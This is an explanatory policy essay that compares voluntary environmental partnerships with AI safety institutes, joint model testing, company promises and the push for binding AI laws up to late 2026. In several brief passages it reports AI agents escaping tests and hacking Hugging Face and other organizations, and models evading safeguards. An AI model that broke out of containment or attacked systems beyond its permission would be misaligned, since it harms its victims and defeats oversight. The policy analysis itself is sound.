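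The two sides met in Nairobi in February 2005, five months before the Partnership's announcement. The European Union proposed phasing out mercury exports by 2011 and opening treaty talks. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the Bush administration opposed a treaty and any deadlines or goals, and proposed partnerships to share information about mercury-free technologies. Governments chose the partnerships. NRDC's *United States Blocks Mandatory Agreement on Cleaning Up World Mercury Pollution* quotes a campaigner who said the United States had "hijacked the process".

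The treaty's supporters did secure an agreement to assess the possibility of a binding treaty at the UN council's next main session in 2007, according to the research institute IISD. At that session governments chose partnerships again, but they also set up a working group to examine the alternatives. The Engineer's *Tackling global mercury pollution* reported that after two more years they would consider whether the voluntary approach had worked or whether to start treaty talks. In February 2009 the new Obama administration announced that it would support a treaty, and Australia, Japan, China and India soon agreed to negotiate. Talks began in 2010, and governments adopted the Minamata Convention in October 2013, more than eight years after the Nairobi meeting.

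The talks began about five years later than the European Union had wanted, and the partnerships may have contributed to the delay by giving reluctant governments something else to agree on. But the UN body normally decided by consensus, so the United States could have blocked talks without offering an alternative. An election ended its opposition, and nothing suggests that the partnerships' results contributed much to the change.

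Once negotiations started, the voluntary programme's experts helped by briefing delegates before each session, and the programme's membership grew rapidly. Supporters of technology cooperation would hope for both effects, but these appeared only after governments had decided to write a treaty.

President Obama reversed American policy on mercury but could not do so on climate. Yang (2015), in *The Minamata Convention on Mercury and the Future of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that the United States adopted the mercury treaty as an executive agreement, largely because it needed no new domestic law. Obama therefore did not need the votes of 67 senators. The treaty was also flexible about mercury from coal-fired power plants, where costs were highest. China and India preferred a voluntary approach to these emissions, and the final text lets countries choose controls that are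 economically viable for them.

The treaty covers only mercury. The European Union had also wanted limits on lead and cadmium, which remain subject to regional agreements and voluntary programmes. Allan suggests that the sources of lead and cadmium were too varied for a single negotiation and that the evidence of a growing global threat was weaker than for mercury. Yet leaded petrol has disappeared from filling stations worldwide without a global treaty. Most countries had banned it on their own through national laws, and a voluntary partnership helped the rest to stop, ending with Algeria in 2021.

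### Forests

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, many industrialized countries wanted a forest convention. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw it as a threat to their control over their land and timber. Governments settled for a non-binding statement of principles. After eight more years of discussion, they created the UN Forum on Forests, where officials review forest policies and promote better management.

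Under its founding resolution, the forum was to consider, within five years, a mandate for a legal framework. This review resembled the one governments later scheduled for mercury, but it did not lead to a treaty. Canada still wanted one, but the United States had turned against the idea, and Brazil and other forested countries remained opposed. Some environmental groups also feared that a weak treaty would legitimize logging. In 2007 governments adopted another non-binding agreement, and in 2015 they extended the forum's work to 2030.

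Governments had refused a treaty eight years before they created the forum, one of Dimitrov's empty institutions. This order of events suggests that the forum concealed a failure more than it acted as a decoy. It may have acted as a decoy after 2000, but it is hard to name an opponent of a treaty that would have accepted binding limits without the forum.

Governments had plenty of data on forest loss. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization regularly compiles national figures on forest area, and its latest assessment found a net loss of about 4 million hectares a year over the decade to 2025. These figures show where forests are disappearing but, unlike the blame matrices for sulphur, they do not show how much damage one country does to another. Much of the damage from logging falls within the country that cuts the trees, and governments deal with the released carbon mainly in the climate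 talks.

Some binding rules have come from importers instead. In 2023 the European Union passed a law to keep products linked to deforestation off its market, though it has postponed the law's start date at least twice.

### Methane

Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere, so cutting it slows warming quickly. The United States launched Methane to Markets in 2004 to help governments and companies find places where capturing the gas would be profitable, such as landfills and coal mines. The programme set no target. It claimed it could cut emissions by the equivalent of 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015, which de Coninck and colleagues considered optimistic. The Global Methane Initiative succeeded it in 2010, added new sectors and encouraged members to write action plans. There was little demand for a separate methane treaty in those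 years, partly because Kyoto's targets already covered the gas.

The Global Methane Pledge of 2021, led by the United States and the European Union, sets a collective goal of cutting human-caused methane emissions by at least 30 percent from 2020 levels by 2030. The goal in the Sydney Declaration is also collective. D'Auria, in *New report shows global progress but not enough in methane reduction*, counts 159 countries and the European Union as signatories, but China, India and Russia have not joined.

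The first UN assessment of the Pledge appeared in November 2025. According to Outlook Business' *Global Methane Progress Significant, Yet Faster Action Needed to Meet 2030 Targets*, methane emissions are on course to rise by 5 percent by 2030, or to fall by 8 percent if countries carry out their current plans. Health Policy Watch's *World falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline* described this as barely a quarter of the target. A year later, the same outlet put the figure at "little more than a third" of the promised cuts. Both fractions could come from the same projections, because an 8 percent fall is about a quarter of the 30 percent target, while the 13-point gap between a 5 percent rise and an 8 percent fall is just over a third of the 35 points needed to reach it.

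Funding has also fallen short. Tracked spending on methane cuts fell from $7.7 billion in 2021 to $5.2 billion in 2023, which was about 4 percent of the estimated annual need, according to UA.News' *France proposes 2030 methane target for oil and gas sector*. Philanthropies promised a further $480 million in November 2026, which would cover well under one percent of one year's need.

Methane measurement has improved much more than methane emissions have fallen. A UN system uses satellites to detect large leaks and alert the governments and companies responsible. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that the system has confirmed action at 46 major sources in 13 countries, with a climate benefit equal to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. The five newest sources account for 125,000 tonnes of methane, which the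 UN equates to nearly 2.5 million cars. At that ratio, 26 million cars equates to about 1.3 million tonnes, less than half a percent of the roughly 350 million tonnes that human activity releases each year. Companies producing 43 percent of the world's oil and gas have also joined a voluntary reporting scheme, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0.

That scheme helped shape a binding law. In 2024 the European Union adopted rules that require energy companies to measure their methane and repair leaks, and importers to show that their suppliers meet similar standards. But on 19 November 2026, European negotiators agreed to delay the law's application by two years, to 2029. The European Parliament and member governments still have to approve the delay. Boursorama's *A la COP31, les contradictions des Européens face au méthane* (2026) attributes the decision to tight oil and gas markets since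 the war in the Middle East, and says that producing countries, including the United States, had fought the law fiercely. Both factors explain the delay better than the existence of a voluntary pledge does.

At the COP31 climate summit in Antalya that month, some leaders treated the Pledge's poor results as a reason to go further. *France Seeks Near-Zero Methane Target For Oil And Gas In COP31 Deal* (Anderson, 2026) reports that France's ecological transition minister, Monique Barbut, wanted the summit's main decision to call for near-zero methane emissions intensity in oil and gas by 2030. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called for a route to a methane treaty. The displacement argument predicts the opposite response. However, few governments went that far, and a declaration calling on countries to turn their commitments into policies and regulations had only seven initial endorsers.

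The draft decision called for faster methane cuts, leak repairs and an end to routine flaring, according to *The Methane Emergency Is Not a False Alarm* (UCLA's STOP Methane Project and Escudero, 2026). The summit ended without an overarching decision, so governments did not adopt the methane text. *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that they disagreed mainly about fossil fuels, carbon capture and finance. Even if adopted, the methane text would have been a political appeal rather than a legal limit.

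### Mission Innovation

Two more recent partnerships also concentrate on technology, as the Asia-Pacific Partnership did. Twenty governments, including all seven of the Partnership's former members, launched Mission Innovation on the opening day of the Paris summit in November 2015. They promised to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years, from about $15 billion a year to $30 billion. This was the closest governments had come to the research programme that Prins and Rayner wanted, though it was still far smaller.

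Mission Innovation's members missed their goal of doubling annual research spending in five years. By their own figures, spending rose by roughly a third, and even that is approximate because each government chose its own baseline and decided which research to count. In 2021 the programme began a second phase, built around shared projects such as clean hydrogen and zero-emission shipping, but members did not repeat the promise to double spending.

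Mission Innovation's main sponsors also wanted the Paris Agreement to succeed, and they launched the two together. Nothing suggests that the programme weakened the Agreement, since the American insistence on non-binding targets was much older. But its record weakens the argument that governments find research promises easier to keep than emission targets. Like those targets, a promise to spend money is vulnerable to a change of government. From 2017 the Trump administration repeatedly proposed deep cuts to American energy research, and Congress had to reject them.

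### The Asia Zero Emission Community

Japan proposed the Asia Zero Emission Community in 2022. Its eleven members are Japan, Australia and nine Southeast Asian countries. They all aim for net-zero emissions but let each country choose its own path, with economic growth and energy security as equal priorities. Governments and companies have announced several hundred projects and memorandums of understanding. Because a memorandum doesn't commit anyone to build anything, this total is a poor guide to the effect on emissions.

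The projects include solar power and electricity grids, but also liquefied natural gas, carbon capture, and equipment for burning ammonia in coal plants. Environmental groups argue that the last three prolong the use of fossil fuels and create customers for Japanese companies. Ammonia contains no carbon, but a coal plant that emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would still emit 0.68 if it got 20 percent of its energy from ammonia. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4. Producers also make most ammonia from natural gas or coal, which releases additional carbon dioxide unless they capture it.

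Japan argues that many Southeast Asian coal plants are young and their owners will not close them soon, so a partial cut in emissions is better than none, and the share of ammonia can rise later. This is reasonable if the plants would run anyway, but it fails if the new equipment leads owners to keep open plants they would otherwise have closed.

The critics' argument suggests a way for partnerships to displace binding limits that the Asia-Pacific Partnership's small budgets hardly allowed. Companies that have spent heavily on new equipment for a coal plant have more to lose from a strict emissions limit and will probably lobby harder against it. So far there is little evidence for or against this. Singapore has kept and raised its carbon tax since joining, and Japan made its emissions trading scheme compulsory for large emitters in 2026, but neither policy was a response to the Community.

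### Conditions for binding rules

The table compares the cases. "Sponsors" are the governments that did most to start or promote the voluntary work.

| Case | Purpose of the voluntary work | Sponsors' attitude to limits | Measurements produced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European air pollution | Find out where sulphur came from | Nordic governments wanted them | Pollution flows between countries | Binding cuts in 1985, eight years after joint monitoring began |
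| Ozone | Research and monitoring | Divided, with the United States in favour | State of the ozone layer | Binding cuts in 1987, after two years |
| Mercury | Share cleaner methods | The United States opposed them until 2009 | Emissions, supply and trade, mostly from UN studies | Treaty in 2013, after eight years |
| Forests | Review and discuss policy | Divided | National forest area, mostly from a separate UN body | No treaty after 26 years |
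| Methane | Find profitable projects, later meet a collective goal | The United States opposed emission caps in 2004; the EU later passed its own law | Satellite detection and company reports | No separate treaty after 22 years |
| Mission Innovation | Double research spending | Supported the Paris Agreement | Members' spending | Spending up by about a third |
| Asia Zero Emission Community | Finance and spread technology | Japan favours flexible national paths | Mainly numbers of projects | No common limits |

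Governments agreed a treaty on mercury even though a sponsor of the voluntary programme opposed binding limits. A scheduled review had kept the treaty option open, but a scheduled review for forests did not lead to one. Good measurements helped with sulphur because they showed each government how its neighbours' emissions were affecting it. Methane still has no treaty, although it is now among the best-measured pollutants and there are many cheap ways to reduce it.

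In all three successes, some governments were already asking for binding limits while the voluntary work went on, and an important opponent then changed its position. That change explains little by itself, because negotiators can rarely conclude a treaty while its main opponents hold out. West Germany changed its position in response to dying forests, American policy on mercury changed with the president, and the ozone talks followed an alarming discovery and a change of position by industry. The voluntary programmes made the treaties easier to write once opponents had changed position, but there is little evidence that they caused those changes.

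Voluntary programmes also seem more likely to lead to treaties when the limits are affordable. Substitutes for CFCs were cheap, and the United States could join the mercury treaty without changing its laws. The Asia-Pacific Partnership had neither advantage. It also had no scheduled review and produced no figures comparable to the blame matrices.

These comparisons are suggestive at best. There are only seven cases, two of which were not intended to lead to limits, and with so few it is easy to find a feature that the successes share by chance. The cases are also not a random selection, since writers on environmental treaties return to ozone and acid rain because they went well, while many voluntary programmes that ended without a treaty have left little record. The newer programmes have also had less time to lead to treaties, and the Methane Pledge is only five years old.

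A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as the more than 60 climate institutions that Rowan found. Researchers would record which governments wanted binding rules when each institution began, then follow members and similar non-member countries for the same number of years.

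## AI safety cooperation and the calls for binding limits since 2023

Governments began organized cooperation on AI safety only in 2023, so AI has a much shorter record than sulphur or mercury. They have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and research their risks, and have made voluntary agreements with one another and with companies. Since then, more people have called for binding legal limits on how companies develop or deploy AI. Some of these limits are already law in Europe and in American states.

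### What an AI safety institute can do

Britain established its AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Much of the British institute's work is testing new models before release. Companies give the institute's staff access to a model, and the staff try to make it do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems or help someone build a biological weapon. They then tell the company what they found so that it can improve its safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

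But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on voluntary access. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have agreed to let it evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If a model did badly in the tests, the institute could warn ministers but could not stop the company from releasing it.

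In car safety, by contrast, the American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

The EU AI Act, a binding law, gives the European Commission powers that the other bodies cooperating on AI testing lack. The Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose AI models and evaluate them itself, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules.

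The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget and roughly a quarter of what American agencies may have received for the Asia-Pacific Partnership in 2008.

Some of the British institute's research money comes from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems act as intended, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund pays for 60 outside projects rather than the institute's testing, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

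### The network and its joint tests

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch a network. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the members as "technical organisations". They agreed to work together on research, testing and guidance, and accepted no limits on AI systems.

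The members have run at least three joint tests. In the first, shortly before the San Francisco meeting, they tested a Meta model and found that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the score. In 2025 they tested models in ten languages, and then tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for problems such as leaking private information.

This work could be useful to legislators. If a law requires models to pass a test, the test must give the same result wherever it is run, and the institutes were learning how to design one that does. But no model had to pass any of the joint tests before its release.

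In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and released a document on best practice in testing, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

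The new name is fairly accurate, since the network's members had focused on testing methods from the start. It may also have made it easier for the Trump administration, which disliked the language of AI safety, to stay in the network.

### New names in London and Washington

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its methods changed less, and it kept testing new models before release.

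In June 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and changed its remit more than Britain had changed its own institute's. The Commerce Department kept the voluntary testing agreements but also told the centre to help protect American companies from binding foreign rules that the department considered burdensome.

The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, when President Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

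Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

The centre still produces guidance. On 16 October 2026, it and two security agencies published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including ways to shut an agent down quickly. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary.

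### Company promises and the White House accord

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, though some missed the deadline. Each promised to state the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The promise was demanding, but each company chose its own thresholds and no government could enforce them.

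The White House accord of 29 September 2026 followed alarming incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked other organizations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

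Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord with Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- technical controls on what models can do, including controls to keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

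None of the accord's layers includes the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous. The accord also sets no common testing method, and the government does not appoint the auditors. Still, a company that lets a capable outsider check its safeguards is doing more than many companies had done before.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign his "super intelligence" accord (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The text allows for governments to put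 its measures into law later.

The United States and China also began talks on AI safety. Senior officials met on 20 September 2026, four days before Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping were due to meet, and pledged further discussions. After the summit, the American government announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Neither country accepted a limit on its own AI systems.

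### Binding rules in Europe and American states

Governments were writing binding rules while they set up the institutes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the first binding treaty on AI, but it exempts national security, lets governments decide how to apply its principles to private companies, and sets no limit on what those companies may build.

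The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024 and goes much further. It bans a few uses of AI and, since August 2025, has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, and the delay has since become law.

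In the United States, the states have acted first. California's legislature passed a strict safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In December 2025, New York adopted a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

Trump signed an order that same month threatening the federal grants of states with "cumbersome" AI rules. The order can discourage state laws but cannot repeal them. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) reports that it drew criticism in Congress and could face legal challenges.

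### Calls for an international agreement

In March 2023, before any AI safety institute existed, thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

A more specific call followed in September 2025, when more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that AI systems must never do or that people must never use them for. With a month left before that deadline, there is no such agreement.

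Companies joined these calls in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in July, concerned the speed of AI development, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for development to slow. OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety rules. These calls are harder to interpret than a scientist's petition, because a company may prefer one national law to many state laws, or may want its competitors to bear the same costs.

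The most important change was that heads of government began making such demands. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which more than 20 leaders endorsed. The leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

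The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a call for "binding safety measures", but the text itself is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text neither defines those levels of capability nor creates a mandatory testing regime, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. Any treaty would need at least the United States and China, since their companies build most of the leading models.

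Membership of the institutes' network did not predict who would sign the Call. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, all founding members, endorsed it. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States, also founding members, were not among the early signatories. The Call remains open, so others may have joined since.

Canada continued to do both. In October it renewed a partnership with Britain to share information and coordinate tests. The announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), mentions that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had signed the Call.

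The UN's own work on AI is still advisory. Its scientific panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control on the day of the launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel can inform treaty negotiations, but governments have not opened any.

### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face led to bills within days. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require companies with the most expensive AI systems to report serious incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut those systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

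The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to others, but the attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

In September a Republican senator, John Kennedy, tried to pass a separate kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on it. Other senators had been discussing a safety law across party lines, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on the morning of 29 September that those talks had stalled. The White House signed its accord with the companies later that day, so senators did not yet have a finished agreement to point to when the talks stalled,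 though some may have known it was coming.

Democrats then won both chambers in November. From January, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support compulsory safety frameworks for the most advanced models. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them.

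A federal law could also weaken existing limits, so support for a national AI law does not always mean support for stricter rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, transparency and incident reports. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

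### Polls that repeated a question

Few polls have asked the same question about AI rules more than once. The most useful exception is a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In late 2022, 62 percent of respondents said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and about two years later 72 percent did. Britain opened its safety institute between the two surveys, but it evidently did not persuade the public that laws were unnecessary. However, many respondents had probably never heard of the institute, and ChatGPT had also made AI much more familiar by the second survey.

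The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, then barely changed, and was 50 percent in 2025. Most of the rise came before the institutes opened, and the question measures worry, not support for rules.

An exit poll in November 2026 found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The figure cannot show a trend, because nobody had asked the question at an earlier election. It also combines concern about AI safety with complaints about electricity bills and land use.

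### Demand as cooperation grew

The table sets the main steps in cooperation beside the main calls and laws for binding limits.

| Date | Cooperation and voluntary promises | Calls and laws for binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | – | Open letter asks for a pause, imposed by governments if necessary |
| November 2023 | Britain establishes its institute; the United States announces one | – |
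| May 2024 | Seoul statement and company commitments | Council of Europe adopts its AI convention |
| August–September 2024 | – | EU AI Act takes effect; Newsom vetoes California's first bill |
| November 2024 | Institutes launch their network | – |
| February–June 2025 | Britain and the United States rename their institutes | – |
| September 2025 | – | Call for red lines; California adopts its second bill |
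| December 2025 | Network drops "safety" from its name | New York adopts its law; Trump orders action against state laws |
| July 2026 | Network releases best-practice document | *Pacing the Frontier* letter; AI Kill Switch Act |
| September 2026 | White House accord; US-China talks | OpenAI asks for national rules; Call for Control; Paul blocks Kennedy's bill |
| October 2026 | Britain and Canada renew their partnership; American agencies publish voluntary practices | Senator Maria Cantwell proposes a framework for federal AI law |
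| November 2026 | – | Democrats win Congress and promise AI safeguards |

Demand for binding limits rose overall, and much of it came from new sources. In 2023 it came mainly from researchers and European legislators. By late 2026 it also came from American states, members of Congress, some AI companies and more than 20 national leaders. The European Union is a partial exception, because it delayed some of the rules it had already adopted.

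The rise in calls for binding limits does not show that cooperation increased demand for them. The sharpest increase followed the incidents of July 2026, which would have alarmed people with or without the institutes. Cooperation also did not grow steadily. The American institute lost staff and stopped publishing results in the same year that calls for American legislation were strongest.

### Officials who linked institutes to laws

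In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, made the clearest statement, and one of the earliest, that an institute should come before legislation. He said his government's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said Britain would build the ability to test AI models instead. He announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech.

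Sunak's reasoning could justify a delay or an indefinite refusal, depending on when a government decides it knows enough. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. After it won the election, ministers planned to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, but by September 2026 they had not introduced a bill. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay mainly to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration rather than to confidence in the institute.

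Newsom also mentioned an institute when he vetoed California's first AI safety bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. But he added that any state law should rest on evidence, and noted that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. California enacted a weaker law a year later. Of the AI cases, this veto comes closest to an official rejecting a binding limit while pointing to an institute, although large AI companies and several members of Congress had also urged Newsom to veto the bill.

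In September 2026, Paul similarly offered Kennedy a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead of a law. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Other Republicans gave different reasons for waiting. One representative told Reuters, "I'm for limited government," in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" when he presented the accord, but he had taken a hands-off position on AI rules well before then.

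Some politicians want to make the institutes' kind of work compulsory. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told Reuters that Congress should pass safety protocols by the end of 2026 and that Britain's could be a template. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell built her framework around federal testing. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that John Hickenlooper, another Democratic senator, wants companies to submit to outside evaluation.

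Officials who used a particular test result to argue for a law are harder to find. In April 2026 the British institute showed that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and used this to promote cooperation with France, Germany and Canada. The leaders who signed the Call for Control did cite AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real computers, but the best-known of those cases came to light through disclosures by the companies and the victims, not through an institute's tests.

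## How far the climate record applies to AI safety cooperation

Some officials have cited AI safety institutes as a reason to delay laws, while others want to make the institutes' tests compulsory. Writers on AI governance also disagree about whether shared research and testing let governments claim progress while avoiding limits, or build the measurements, trust and expertise that limits require.

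### Substitute or preparation

*Safety first?* (2024), by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, makes the fullest case that testing has taken the place of rules. It observes that most governments, apart from the European Union and China, had chosen not to write binding rules for advanced AI, and that several had set up institutes "instead".

It also objected to how little the British institute could demand. By May 2024, three of the four largest developers had reportedly failed to give the institute early access to their latest models. Even with access, testers could usually only send prompts to a model, not see its training data. A company could also change a model after the test and release a version no outsider had checked. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing a drug by the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

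Access has since improved. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), no other independent body has matched the British institute's role in testing leading companies' models before release. But the Ada Lovelace Institute repeated its main criticism in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that Ada Lovelace found the British institute has world-class technical skills but still relies on companies' cooperation and is disconnected from regulators. Ada Lovelace wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release.

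The UK government promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the institute's evidence would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". An article on the OECD's AI website predicts that joint work will build trust between countries, and suggests that institutes could agree on compatible thresholds for deciding which models a law covers. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the institutes a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy.

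Partnerships on AI safety might lead to a treaty like the one *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes. Under that treaty, companies would need audits to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. A network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The two views overlap. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants public research on AI safety, and the proposed treaty would give AI safety institutes the kind of power that the Ada Lovelace Institute says they lack. The views differ mostly on whether testing will lead to binding limits without further pressure.

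Some writers see less need for treaties. *Soft Law in International AI Governance* proposes five components, including a global observatory and ways to certify that organizations meet standards, and says only one requires a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents domestic regulation, an international agency, an agreement on AI chips and a joint American-led project as steps that reinforce one another.

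### What AI writers have taken from climate policy

The Asia-Pacific Partnership appears only briefly in the AI literature. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses it to illustrate how separate agreements might attract powerful countries that would reject a comprehensive treaty. The paper notes that "some claim" the Partnership helped climate governance by bypassing deadlock in the UN talks and securing non-binding commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind. The Partnership did bring in such countries, but there is little sign that it eased the deadlock.

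Cihon and colleagues also made the opposite argument in their paper, writing that governments may satisfy domestic critics by moving an issue to a "toothless forum" and that an ineffective central institution can become "a blockade against better efforts". They did not apply either point to the Partnership, and nobody appears to have compared the Partnership with AI safety cooperation in detail.

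*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that joint safety research could resemble the scientific cooperation behind climate agreements, but warns that AI develops faster and has more immediate competitive stakes. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn From Climate Change* describes the early momentum for binding commitments at Berlin in 1995 and the non-binding declarations that came later. Neither comparison addresses the problem of a partnership promoted by governments that had refused a treaty.

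### Whether there was a treaty to displace

Critics of the Partnership could name the commitment at risk: Kyoto's next round of targets. AI has no equivalent. Among the main international instruments listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty but does not limit what companies may build, the G7's code for AI developers is voluntary, and the AI summits produce declarations.

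The institutes cannot have weakened an international cap on AI, because none existed. They might have kept governments from negotiating one, but that is hard to test without a draft or a timetable. Domestic laws are easier to examine because California and Britain were both considering specific limits. California had a bill that its governor vetoed, and Britain's government had promised one.

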